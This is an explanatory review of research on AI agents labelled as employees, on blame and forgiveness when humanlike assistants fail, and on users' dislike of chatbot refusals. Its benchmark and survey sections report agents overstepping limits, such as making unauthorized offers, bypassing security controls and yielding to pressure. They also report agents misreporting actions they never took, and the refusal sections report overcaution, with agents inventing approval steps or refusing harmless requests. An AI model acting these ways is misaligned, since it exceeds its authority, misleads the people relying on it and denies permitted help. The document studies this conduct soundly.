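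Across all 813 managers, calling the drafter an AI employee had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Managers told about the AI employee, ALEX-3, found about as many errors as those told about a tool. They were no more likely to ask for another reviewer when asking carried a risk, and they took about as much responsibility for the documents.

The differences appeared among managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on their org charts. The figures below for the AI employee are the average for the AI tool plus the estimated effect.

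| Managers whose organizations list AI agents on charts | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Review score (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Share of errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for another reviewer | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The review score fell by 7 points, or about 16 percent, and requests for another reviewer rose by 22 points, or 44 percent. Wiles and colleagues found no comparable changes when they told managers in these organizations that a human employee had written the documents. They conclude that managers treat an AI employee as neither a tool nor a human subordinate.

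Their explanation is that the label only works where people find it believable. A manager who has never seen an AI agent on an org chart may take "ALEX-3, your direct report" as a figure of speech, while one whose company already has such agents may treat the documents as someone else's work. In HCAMag's article about the research, *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares the label to naming a spreadsheet Steve. People usually blame themselves for mistakes they make in a spreadsheet, but after calling it Steve for long enough, they might start to think Steve made them.

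The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the percentages make it seem. If the share of managers with AI agents on their charts was the same in the experiment as in the survey, the subgroup had about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each description. Wiles and colleagues could not randomly assign managers to organizations, so the subgroup may differ from the rest in other ways. They checked whether working in technology, working for a large company or using AI daily produced the same pattern, and none did. The difference between the two groups of managers is clearest for requests for another reviewer. For responsibility, it is statistically significant only at the looser 10 percent level.

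### A file with 25 errors

The review score combines two things. Recall (R) is the share of the errors that a manager catches. Precision (P) is the share of the manager's flags that mark a real error. The score, called F1, is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A 16 percent fall in this score is not the same as catching 16 percent fewer errors. Suppose two managers from the subgroup review a budget file containing 25 errors, and both perform exactly at their group's average.

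The first manager believes an AI tool wrote the file. She catches 37 percent of the errors, or about 9. Her precision is 70 percent, so she flags about 13 passages, of which 4 are fine. The second manager believes an AI employee wrote it. He catches 30 percent of the errors, or 7 or 8. His precision is about 62 percent, so he flags about 12 passages, of which 4 or 5 are fine.

The label accounts for one or two missed errors in this file. The first manager misses sixteen anyway, perhaps partly because she is under time pressure. A company could therefore improve its reviews more by finding out why managers miss so many errors in general than by renaming the agent. The second manager flags nearly as many passages as the first, so he doesn't seem to have stopped working, but his flags are less accurate.

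Requests for another reviewer are hard to interpret because almost every manager made one when asking had no penalty. Wiles and colleagues therefore gave prize tickets to managers who asked for help after catching fewer than half of the errors, and took tickets away from those who asked after catching more. Since the average manager caught well under half, asking was usually the right decision. In the subgroup, the AI employee label increased the share of managers who made the right decision by an estimated 17 percentage points.

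*Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, as saying that managers were "passing the buck" and creating work for others. The extra work is real, but it is sensible for a manager who has reviewed a document badly to ask for a second opinion, because the second reviewer might catch what the first one missed.

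For the office worker, the most relevant danger is probably overlooking partial compliance. A manager who checks an AI employee's work less accurately may also be more likely to miss a refusal the agent hasn't mentioned. Wiles and colleagues didn't test this directly, because they planted errors rather than omissions.

### Sixteen percent or eighteen?

A different number began to circulate after members of the team published an article in *Harvard Business Review* in May 2026. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a short notice about the article, reports that managers "identified 18% fewer errors" when the researchers framed the AI as an employee. The notice does not limit this finding to managers with AI agents on their organization charts, and neither does O’Donnell (2026) in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, a column for *MIT Technology Review*.

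The 18 percent almost certainly describes the same subgroup. State of Brand's *New Data Proves Your 'AI Employee' Is Destroying Trust* (2026), a marketing outlet's summary of the same article, attributes the figure to managers whose organizations had already put AI agents on their org charts. The other numbers in BCG's notice also match the subgroup in the March draft. Personal responsibility fell by 9 points and responsibility assigned to the AI rose by 8, but the changes for all managers were much smaller.

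The gap between 16 and 18 percent may come from the choice of measure. The 16 percent in the March draft is the fall in F1. The share of errors caught fell from 37 to 30 percent, a relative fall of about 19 percent, so an article that counted errors would report a number close to 18. This is a guess, and a small revision to the data could also explain the gap. HCAMag reports that the team's newer version of the paper, released in July, still gives a fall of about 16 percent, and still only for managers whose organizations list AI agents on their charts. Krass also gives 16 percent in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, published by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and states that the differences among managers as a whole were not significant.

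The claim that the employee label makes people fear for their jobs has a similar problem. Rogelberg reports that participants whose documents came from an AI employee were more worried that AI would replace them and had less trust in how their company would use it. In the March draft, however, these worries are correlated with how a manager's own leaders talk about AI, and the experiment found that the label had no effect on job insecurity. Leaders who talk about AI teammates may run companies where people have other reasons to worry.

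### Agents in a colleague's job

Comparing agents to colleagues also raises the question of whether they behave like good ones. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests this by giving AI agents a simulated day at work. Its 100 tasks span 60 occupations. In each task, the agent gets a job, a folder of background material and access to email, chat, a calendar and files. Other language models play its coworkers, who have their own goals and authority. A language model grades the agent on a list of things it had to do or avoid, and the agent passes only if it meets every requirement.

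The work is ordinary. In one task, the agent is a programming director at a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. The agent has to update the listings, tell the newsroom and deal with an advertiser who had bought time during the show. It may not offer the advertiser a new slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. OpenAI's Astra 6.2, the best agent tested, did everything correctly on one of its three attempts. On the other two, it offered the advertiser airtime without approval. It later tried to withdraw one of the offers, but the advertiser had already read it.

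Astra 6.2 passed 84 percent of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 50 percent all three times. On average, agents met 93 percent of the requirements they could satisfy alone with the information they had. They met 70 percent of those that depended on other people, such as waiting for approval or telling the right person. When those requirements called for discretion or fairness towards colleagues, agents met 61 percent.

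Barres and colleagues used a language model to sort about 6,200 failures by what the agent had done. Several of the categories correspond closely to what people expect of a colleague who can't or won't do something:

| What a good colleague would do | What the agent did instead | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Warn people about a problem | Noticed a problem or decision and did not tell the person who had to act on it | 532 |
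| Keep to a rule under pressure | Knew the rule, or who had the authority to decide, and gave way to someone without that authority | 271 |
| Respect other people's decisions | Narrowed, reversed or blocked a decision that belonged to someone else | 309 |
| Refuse without revealing the secret | Declined to share something, but hinted at what it was | 333 |
| Give a clear no | Softened a firm no or other bad news, leaving someone with false hope | 122 |

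The 271 cases in which an agent gave in to pressure matter most for a restricted agent. In these cases, the agent accepted a change, demand or false claim even though it had reason not to, and the person pressing it was sometimes a manager or the owner of the business. An agent with this weakness might refuse an office worker's request to write about staff departures and then agree when her boss insists, although neither of them has permission to see the records. She might conclude that the refusal was never serious.

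Agents also made the opposite mistake by inventing approval steps in some of the 309 cases where they overrode someone else's decision. To the person waiting, this would look much like a false refusal. A company can't fix both problems by making its agent more or less compliant in general, because the agent has to identify who is allowed to decide what.

Hinting at the withheld information is a problem particular to refusals. Suppose a worker asks why a colleague left, and the agent replies that it can't discuss anyone's medical history. By refusing this way, the agent has revealed that the reason was medical. Such hints were the most common failure of discretion and fairness, making up 29 percent of those failures for the three strongest configurations and 20 percent for agents overall.

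When Barres and colleagues let models reason for longer, the models failed to take required actions 30 percent less often, but took forbidden actions only 10 percent less often. Overall progress has been fast. The earliest model they tested, which OpenAI released in April 2026, passed 20 percent of tasks on a single attempt, while Astra 6.2, released in November, passed 68 percent.

Professionals who took the agent's place in some of the tasks also struggled, meeting 56 percent of the requirements for discretion and fairness, compared with 57 percent for the average agent. Astra 6.2 did better than the professionals in every category. The comparison favours the agents, since the professionals were new to the company and worked with a clock that ran eight times faster than normal. The benchmark is also harder than a typical day at work, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least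 one of four models had failed. These results don't show that agents are worse than an average colleague, though they do fall short of a good one.

Barres and colleagues also asked five models to read records of the workdays, without seeing the grading requirements, and judge whether the agent had handled each day well. Four of the five missed more than half of the failed days. In the television task, some of the models described the unauthorized offer and approved of it. A manager who has another AI system review an agent's work may therefore gain little if that system hasn't been told the rules.

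### Whether to call an agent a colleague

The main argument for calling AI a teammate or employee is that people already know how to delegate a task to a colleague, say what is off limits, ask for progress reports and decide who has the final say. In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Fuller (2026) argues that companies should treat agents less like new technology and more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation. He thinks this helps leaders decide which work to leave to people, and makes agents easier to understand and adopt.

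*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes a related case for borrowing ideas from human organizations when designing systems that delegate to AI. One is the principal-agent problem, which arises when the person doing a job has different aims from the person who assigned it. Another is the authority gradient, a difference in rank that can stop junior people from challenging senior ones. Some agents in CoworkerBench gave way to a manager, which suggests that the authority gradient applies to AI too, whatever the cause inside the model.

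Leaders also have less practical reasons for calling AI an employee. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues write that leaders expect the label to make AI feel less foreign to workers, or to signal ambition to investors and customers. The researchers' experiment found no meaningful increase in people's intention to adopt AI. However, it can't show much about reluctant workers, because in the March draft about 90 percent of the managers told about an AI tool already wanted to adopt AI, which left almost no room for the employee label to raise the figure.

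The strongest objection concerns responsibility. Wiles and colleagues describe a gap between the party people hold responsible and the party that can face consequences. A company can retrain, demote or dismiss an employee who makes a serious mistake, but it can't do this to an AI system in the ordinary sense. If managers start to blame the system, perhaps nobody will feel responsible for the result. Krass quotes a manager whose company has an agent named Kevin. When something goes wrong, people there ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" They might do better to ask who gave Kevin the task and who checked the result.

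O'Donnell worries that the same habit will spread to medicine, education and war, where people could find it convenient to blame agents for bad human decisions. He also argues that calling an agent a coworker makes people expect too much of it. Khadpe and colleagues' findings on competence give this second argument some support.

The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Fuller wants companies to keep people responsible for oversight and risk. Wiles and colleagues recommend that a named person answer for each agent's work and that companies set minimum standards for reviewing it. Kropp told *Fortune* that the team does not oppose naming agents or putting them on organization charts, as long as companies manage the effects. Both sides seem to agree that an agent needs a written role with limits, but they still disagree about whether it also needs a name and a place among the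 staff.

The evidence so far gives little reason to think that the benefits Fuller describes depend on presenting the agent as an employee. They come from deciding what the agent does and checking how well it does it, and a company can do both for software. The harms that Wiles and colleagues found may come from the agent's name, its place on the organization chart, or the idea that someone else did the work. An experiment that gave a tool a detailed job description, but no name or manager, would help separate these possible causes.

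Only some of a colleague's habits are worth copying when an AI agent refuses a request. The reporting agent could tell the office worker before it starts that it doesn't handle staff records, and that the human resources director decides who may see them. But it should not change its answer, as a colleague might, because someone senior is annoyed. Her company can build both behaviors into the agent without calling it a colleague.

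## Blame, anger and forgiveness when a humanlike assistant fails

Suppose an AI agent writes the costs section of a report but counts one month's rent twice. An office worker who thinks of the agent as a colleague might forgive the error, because colleagues make mistakes too. Or she might be angrier than she would be with a spreadsheet, because a colleague should have checked. Researchers have found evidence for both reactions, which have conflicting implications for whether companies should give a chatbot a name and a face.

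### Customers who arrive angry

The best-known evidence that people find it harder to forgive a humanlike assistant's failures comes from customer service. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues explain the effect through customers' expectations and anger. A name, a face and the word "I" make a chatbot seem able to plan and act for itself, so customers expect it to do more for them. When it performs the same as a plain chatbot, it falls further short of those expectations. Calm customers tend to let this pass, but angry people are more inclined to hold someone responsible and punish them, which a customer can do by leaving a bad rating or buying elsewhere.

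Crolic and colleagues first looked for this pattern in the records of a mobile phone company. Its chatbot appeared as a cartoon of a young woman, with a name and a profile page listing her likes and dislikes. Customers in one European country had 461,689 conversations with it between September 2016 and August 2017 and rated 34,639 of them, with an average of 2.2 stars out of five. Every customer saw the same character, so the researchers used how often a customer mentioned its name as a sign of treating it like a person. They measured anger by the share of angry words. Among customers who used angry words, those who also used the name gave lower ratings. Among the rest, using the name had no clear link with the rating.

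These records are weak evidence on their own. Customers rarely used the chatbot's name, and one who typed "thanks for nothing" followed by the name may have been sarcastic because the conversation had gone badly. Crolic and colleagues therefore ran four experiments, controlling both the customer's mood and the chatbot's design.

Participants imagined having a problem with a camera they wanted for a trip. For some, the story included irritations meant to make them angry, such as a long wait on hold and a series of unhelpful representatives. Participants then chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", who had a face and used the word "I". Both chatbots followed the same script, which usually ended without a clear solution. The table gives the average ratings from angry participants whose chats ended that way.

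| Experiment (people analyzed, including other groups) | What they rated | Plain chatbot | Jamie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken camera (197) | Satisfaction, out of 5 | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Question about a camera (365) | The company, out of 7 | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Question about a camera (171) | Intention to buy, out of 7 | 3.57 | 2.73 |
| Question about a camera (302) | The company, out of 7 | 4.63 | 3.90 |

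Calm participants' ratings of Jamie and the plain chatbot did not differ significantly. In a companion experiment, sad participants were more satisfied with Jamie (2.53 stars) than with the plain chatbot (1.90). Among angry participants, Jamie did no harm when the chatbot solved their problem.

A warning also helped in the last experiment, where some participants read beforehand that the chatbot would do its best but that some situations were too complex for it, so they should not get their hopes too high. With this warning, the company's rating was about the same after a chat with Jamie (4.32) as after a chat with the plain chatbot (4.25). However, the company's rating after a chat with the plain chatbot was lower with the warning than without it. That difference may be due to chance, but telling customers to expect little could hurt a company's rating.

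The evidence for the start of the chain is good. Before they chatted, participants expected more of Jamie than of the plain chatbot (5.50 against 4.94 out of seven), and afterwards they thought the two had performed about equally well. The later steps have less support. Crolic and colleagues tested whether high expectations did more damage among angry participants than among calm ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Despite the paper's title, none of the experiments measured blame, which the researchers inferred from the low ratings.

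It is also unclear how much anger the effect requires. Before the experiments, separate groups rated how angry each story would make them. The calm version of the broken-camera story scored 5.46 out of seven, the same as the angry version of the story used in the other three experiments. Jamie did harm only with the angry version, so the amount of anger alone probably does not explain the effect. Both of the angry versions described representatives who had already let the customer down. Perhaps a friendly, humanlike assistant is most annoying when the company has just wasted the customer's time.

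### Errors that seem human

Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Normality*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that when a plain machine makes a mistake, something has obviously gone wrong, and the user wants to know what. A small mistake by a humanlike assistant still seems fairly normal, because people expect humans to err, so the user is less likely to look for a cause or be dissatisfied. Two experiments generally supported this account. Brendel and colleagues conclude that a humanlike design matters most for assistants that are likely to make errors, including those built on language models.

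People usually look for a cause before they blame someone, so a user who never asks what went wrong may never blame anyone. This helps her stay satisfied, but it may not be in her interest. If the office worker treats the double-counted rent as an ordinary slip, she may not check whether the agent counted anything else twice.

An earlier paper by Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues, *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents* (2023), found that seeing a chatbot as more humanlike had two opposing effects on users' frustration when it made a series of errors. It directly increased frustration, but it also made users more satisfied with the service, which reduced frustration. An experiment that measured only total frustration could therefore find an increase, a decrease or no change, depending on which effect was larger. Frustrated users were also less likely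 to use highly offensive words towards a more humanlike chatbot.

*When Chatbots Cause Trouble* (Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues) compared failures by human staff, humanlike chatbots and plain chatbots in three experiments, two on restaurant bookings (296 and 169 people) and one on doctors' appointments (176 people). The experiments measured brand avoidance, which means staying away from a company even though its products are available and affordable. People avoided the company most after a plain chatbot failed, less after a humanlike one failed, and least after a person failed.

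Kuanr and colleagues attribute this to how much control customers feel they have. A customer can reason with a member of staff and work with them to fix the problem, and a humanlike chatbot seems to allow some of this. A plain chatbot leaves the customer feeling stuck and distressed, so she gives up on the company. Kuanr's team advises companies to choose humanlike chatbots, whereas Crolic and colleagues recommend plain ones for customers who are already angry.

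### What could reconcile the results

The customer's mood beforehand is the most promising explanation. Crolic and colleagues found harm only among angry people, and someone booking a table has no particular reason to be angry before the chatbot fails. If this is right, it matters whether the customer was already angry or the assistant made her angry. A user may find it endearing the first time an agent misreads her request, but be angry by the fourth time, a few minutes later.

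A humanlike manner doesn't seem to become a disadvantage when the stakes are high. Kuanr and colleagues found that failures in more critical services led to more avoidance overall, but that a friendly, sympathetic conversational style worked better than a brisk one in those services, particularly for humanlike chatbots.

The kind of error probably matters, but these experiments don't establish how. The argument in *Artificial Normality* applies to minor errors and should hold best for those a person might make. A tired colleague might count the rent twice but would be unlikely to invent a supplier with an address and a tax number. An agent that invents one may stop seeming normal, however friendly it is.

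Designs also differ in what they lead users to expect. Crolic and colleagues mostly asked about expectations of getting things done, such as whether Jamie would take action and be proactive. The friendly style that Kuanr and colleagues tested consists of greetings, small talk and emotional support, which do little to raise expectations about results. This difference fits Khadpe and colleagues' finding that implied competence lowers people's ratings of a chatbot after they use it, while implied warmth raises them. A friendly assistant that is modest about its abilities, roughly like Jamie with a warning, should therefore avoid most of the harm.

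Researchers also disagree about whom people blame. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) reviews conflicting results on whether people blame a machine more when it seems to act for itself. In an experiment by Furlough and colleagues, people blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as a human, and a non-autonomous robot about as much as the surroundings. In another experiment, people assigned more responsibility to partners that seemed to have less agency. Kuanr and colleagues cite work by Pavone and colleagues in which customers blamed the company more than its chatbot, because the chatbot seemed to have little control. Customers might shift some of this blame to a more humanlike chatbot, as some of the managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment did with the AI employee. But this does not necessarily help the company, since angry participants in Crolic and colleagues' research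 rated the company lower after talking to Jamie, a humanlike chatbot.

Users may also apply their prejudices about people to a humanlike assistant. Stedtler and Leventi describe an experiment in which male participants liked male robots that rejected morally questionable commands, but not female robots that did the same. Some users may likewise be less forgiving when an assistant with a woman's name refuses a request.

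### Apologies and admissions

Most assistants apologize readily, and *Who's Sorry Now* compares three ways of doing it. A rote apology just says sorry. An explanatory apology describes how the mistake came about, and an empathic one concentrates on the harm and expresses regret. In the experiment, 162 people read conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice and chose between pairs of apologies. The chatbot had made one of three mistakes:

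- It suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who had said she liked problem solving and teamwork.
- It cited an article that did not exist.
- It gave her the wrong time for a reservation.

People generally preferred the explanatory apology. But when the chatbot gave stereotyped career advice, they preferred the empathic one, because it acknowledged how the remark might feel. They had no clear preference when the chatbot invented an article, although they considered this a serious mistake.

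Each apology came with a successful correction, and Alice always ended the conversation satisfied. The experiment therefore shows only which apology people like once the problem is fixed. Evidence from real conversations suggests that an apology may not help when the problem remains.

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, analyzed 777,453 English conversations from a website where people tested and compared language models between April and August 2023. They used a list of hostile phrases to search for messages that insulted, threatened or pressured the model. The search flagged 3.2 percent of messages sent after the model apologized and 1.7 percent of those sent after other replies. When they controlled for features such as the length of the model's reply, the odds of a flagged message were 56 percent higher after an apology.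 The figure fell to 25 percent when they also controlled for whether the user's previous message was hostile.

Models apologize when something has gone wrong, and users get angry for the same reason, so the association does not prove that apologies provoke people. Models with higher overall apology rates received less hostility, which Zeng and colleagues attribute mainly to better-trained models frustrating people less and attracting calmer users. Still, more than half of the genuine apologies they checked only deflected the complaint, which is of little use to someone who has pointed out the same error three times and wants it corrected.

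Showing awareness of a mistake may help even when the apology is brief. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve six shape puzzles with a robot arm that failed on three of them. It froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle in the wrong place, or moved to place a piece that it had failed to pick up. The researchers varied how the robot reacted:

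| Awareness | What the robot did after failing |
|---|---|
| None | Carried on as if nothing had happened |
| Partial | Said that something might have gone wrong, apologized and asked the person to fix it if necessary |
| Full | Named the mistake and apologized, then corrected it if it had misplaced or dropped a piece |

People trusted the robot more and thought it more intelligent when it showed partial or full awareness of its mistakes, especially after it had misplaced or failed to grip a piece. Partial awareness helped even though the robot did not identify what was wrong and left the person to fix it. But both aware versions also apologized, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of admitting a mistake from that of apologizing.

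People lost less trust in the robot when it repeated one kind of failure than when it failed in three different ways. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that people adapt more easily to a predictable weakness. If this also applies to software, users may find it easier to work with an agent that consistently makes mistakes with dates than with one whose errors seem random.

Some attempts to repair trust can backfire. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than a robot that had not responded to its failure. Many assistants do not learn from a conversation once it is over, so they often cannot keep a promise never to repeat an error. The best repair may also depend on whether the agent seems humanlike. According to *Who's Sorry Now*, Kim and Song found that humanlike agents regained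 more trust by blaming themselves, while machinelike agents did better by blaming outside causes. An assistant should give either explanation only when it is true.

These results apply to failures and may not carry over to refusals. *Who's Sorry Now* draws on the philosopher Nick Smith, who describes a full apology as requiring the speaker to stop endorsing the original decision and commit to doing better. An assistant that was right to refuse can do neither, because it would refuse again. Its polite "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is closer to the recorded apology callers hear on hold, and is unlikely to repair much.

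### Carrying on after an agent fails

Agents act on the user's behalf, so their mistakes can do more damage than a bad answer. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from Reddit communities about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way the user had not expected, and sorted the incidents into 23 types. The most common complaint, at 15 percent of incidents, was that the agent kept running without making progress. In 13 percent the agent ignored an explicit instruction, and in 10 percent it reported an action it had never taken.

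Reddit users may post mainly about the most annoying or surprising incidents, so the researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Each participant read about five types of failure, said whether they had encountered them, and rated how serious they were. The table shows the types that stood out as least and most serious.

| What the agent did | Estimated severity, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
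| Misstated what tools it had | 1.8 |
| Asked for permission it did not need | 1.9 |
| Stopped before the task was finished | 2.4 |
| Exposed private information | 4.1 |
| Bypassed a security control | 4.2 |

Participants rated failures in which the agent does too much as the most serious, while the least serious were mostly ones in which it does too little. One type of failure, misstating what tools it has, can closely resemble a false refusal. For example, one Reddit user described an agent that said it could not send email when it had a connected account. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, and nearly half of the participants were software engineers, who may be used to restarting a stalled program. Even so, the ratings suggest that experienced users would rather have an agent stop too soon than ignore a limit.

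People who had experienced a failure were more forgiving than people who had only read about it. They rated it 0.6 points less serious than participants who thought it plausible but had never experienced it, and their willingness to delegate again was 0.9 points higher on a five-point scale. Mittal and colleagues compare this to research on risky choices, in which people give more weight to a danger they read about than to one they have lived through. Recruitment could also explain the difference. The researchers recruited people who use agents often, so the survey would have missed anyone who gave up after a terrible experience.

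For people who kept using agents after a failure, forgiveness meant giving the agent another task and watching it more closely. The most common long-term response was to change the instructions they gave, which made up 36 percent of the measures described by people who had experienced a failure. Others restricted what the agent could do without asking, especially after it had overstepped its authority, or checked its work by hand after it had misreported what it did. One participant threw away an agent's changes, made the correction manually, and then began to review every change instead of trusting the agent's summary. This participant called the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again.

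Users may also seem more forgiving than they are because they don't recall some failures. When the researchers asked participants to recall a failure without any prompting, only about half described a specific one. None mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it.

### Swearing at chatbots

In November 2026, the company Searchable reported that about a third of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted one (Cawley, 2026, *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, TechRadar). It had analyzed messages sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that 52 percent of the hostile messages followed an ignored instruction, a wrong or invented answer, or a misunderstanding, and 8 percent followed a safety refusal or a lecture.

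葉 also reports that users solved their problem in 24 percent of cases when they insulted the chatbot and 35 percent when they did not. 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*, a Ukrainian report, presents this as evidence that rudeness makes the answers worse. Bad answers could just as easily cause the rudeness, because people swear more at a chatbot that is failing to solve their problem.

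24 Канал puts the sample at 8 million messages and describes the exchanges as voluntary, which suggests that users chose to share them. People who share their chats with a company may not be typical. Surveys give very different figures, partly because they ask different questions. In a Talker Research survey of 2,000 people, only 7 percent described themselves as sometimes impolite to AI. But according to TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*, most people in a survey by the chatbot company Tidio had sworn at a chatbot at least once, and many were polite and rude in the same conversation.

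Hostile messages are much rarer than hostile users. After correcting for false alarms, Zeng and colleagues estimated that 0.9 percent of users' messages mistreated the model, and much of this was pressure to break its rules or produce sexual content. If hostile messages were spread randomly at that rate, a user who sent 45 messages would have about a one in three chance of sending at least one, but in reality they cluster. Flagged profanity, insults and threats rose from 0.8 percent of first messages to 1.3 percent of twelfth messages, while attempts to override the model's rules were most common at the start.

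Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has prohibited sustained and needless abuse or cruelty towards Claude. This presumably does not cover a user who swears once at a wrong answer.

Refusals come before only 8 percent of the hostile messages in Searchable's figures, but that share depends partly on how often assistants refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant makes 200 errors and refuses 20 requests, and that 52 hostile messages follow the errors and 8 follow the refusals. Users would then have reacted with hostility to 26 percent of the errors and 40 percent of the refusals. Searchable's breakdown doesn't include the number of refusals, so it can't show whether errors or refusals provoke people more. Zeng and colleagues found that the odds of a hostile message were about twice as high after a refusal as after other replies, and still 72 percent higher when they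 adjusted for earlier hostility. But many people on that website were deliberately testing what the models would refuse, and they may have reacted differently from an office worker who just wanted her report.

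## Why users dislike refusals, and which ones they dislike most

When the office worker asks her reporting agent for a section on staff departures, the agent might say that it can't write one because it has no access to staff records. It might refuse because describing why people left would expose private information. Or it might write the section but add that including it would be a mistake. In that case it disagrees with her but doesn't refuse. Any of these replies might annoy her, but users seem to dislike it most when the agent is unwilling to do what they ask.

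*Cannot or Should Not?* sorts 16 kinds of refusal by whether they stem from inability or unwillingness, because earlier classifications often covered only what a model should not do. A stock message can hide which reason applies, and sometimes both do. For example, an agent may be unable to open staff records because someone at the company decided it shouldn't have access. If it says only that it cannot open them, the statement is true but leaves out that decision.

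### How a refusal can imply a judgment

Linguists who study politeness use "face" for the self-image that people want others to respect. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI. People want others to approve of them, and they want to act without interference. A refusal threatens both wishes, but the reason for it affects who seems to be at fault.

| Reason | What the agent might reply | Who seems responsible |
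|---|---|---|
| Inability | "I don't have access to staff records." | The agent |
| Policy | "Company rules don't let me write about departures." | Whoever made the rules |
| Ethics | "It would be wrong to expose your colleagues' private lives." | The worker, for asking |

If the human resources director had asked the worker for this section, the ethical reply would accuse the worker of prying when she was only doing her job. Some of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed felt insulted, and even watched, when an assistant mistook an innocent message for a risky one. Models can also misjudge the rule itself. Li and colleagues cite work by Pattison and colleagues in which models declined to help people evade rules whether the rules were just, unjust or absurd.

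Recent models often give ethical reasons for refusing. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models complied at least partly with 21 percent of the requests, and when they didn't comply, most models usually gave an ethical reason. Because all the requests were harmful, the study doesn't measure how often someone with an ordinary request would get such a reply.

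Feeling judged may not be the only reason users resent refusals. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), a small study, asked people about an AI that made demoralizing remarks to someone who'd had a bad day. Some objected that the AI hadn't given the positive response the person asked for, and saw this as a failure to be properly subservient. Users with that view would probably resent an assistant saying it will not do something, however politely it said so.

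### Votes against refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured how much users dislike refusals using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user types a request, sees replies from two language models side by side, and votes for one or declares a tie. Pasch analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single request.

Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a small language model to label the rest. A refusal counted as ethical if the assistant declined for reasons of safety, law or propriety, as when a user asked how to hack a computer. It counted as technical if the assistant lacked the ability or information, as when a user asked for the current price of gold. Refusals that gave both kinds of reason counted as ethical. Pasch put disclaimers in separate categories because they mention a concern or limitation but still attempt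 the task. The classifier matched the hand labels 88 percent of the time on replies it had not seen.

| Kind of reply | Share of replies | Won, against any reply | Won, against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87% | 36% | – |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 1% | 38% | 27% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 6% | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3% | 16% | 13% |
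| Ethical refusal | 3% | 8% | 4% |

Ordinary answers won only 36 percent of the time because many comparisons ended in a tie. After adjusting for the models involved and the length and relevance of the replies, Pasch found that a technical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 21 percentage points and an ethical refusal by 37.

The disclaimers help separate two possible complaints, that the model moralized and that it didn't do the task. After the same adjustments, an ethical disclaimer lowered the chance of winning by only 7 points, slightly less than a technical one (10 points). Users therefore don't seem to mind an ethical concern much if the model still does what they asked. The comparison is imperfect because models probably refused the more serious requests and added disclaimers to the milder ones.

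The judgment explanation has other gaps. Pasch's example of an ethical refusal, "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", contains no moral language, so some users who voted against ethical refusals may have disliked the lack of an explanation, although they could have guessed the reason. The alternatives to ethical and technical refusals also differed. A user who asked for the price of gold might have had to choose between a technical refusal and an invented number, but a user who asked for a joke and got an ethical refusal could often choose a good joke instead.

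### When the request is clearly harmful

Users were somewhat more tolerant when a refusal had an obvious justification. Pasch used an OpenAI tool that flags harmful content to check the requests that had led to ethical refusals. Refusals of flagged requests won 11 percent of the time and lost 43 percent, while refusals of unflagged ones won 7 percent and lost 55 percent. The win rate was 17 percent for requests flagged as hateful, though there were only 41 of these, and 15 percent for those about illegal activity.

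Even these refusals won less than half as often as ordinary answers. Part of the improvement may also have come from the responses they were compared with. If someone asks for help with a crime, both models may refuse, and the user must then choose between two refusals or declare a tie. About half of the comparisons involving illegal activity were ties.

Refusals of sexual and violent requests each won only 5 percent of their comparisons. Pasch reports identical rates of wins, losses and ties for the two categories, although one had 42 requests and the other 234, so one row may be a copying error. Pasch cautions that views about such content depend on culture and on whether children use the service.

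Seventy percent of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds were not flagged. Many were harmless or ambiguous, such as light-hearted jokes or questions about cheating in a video game. Much of the dislike in these votes may therefore be a reasonable response to models that refused too often.

### Why the votes may exaggerate the dislike

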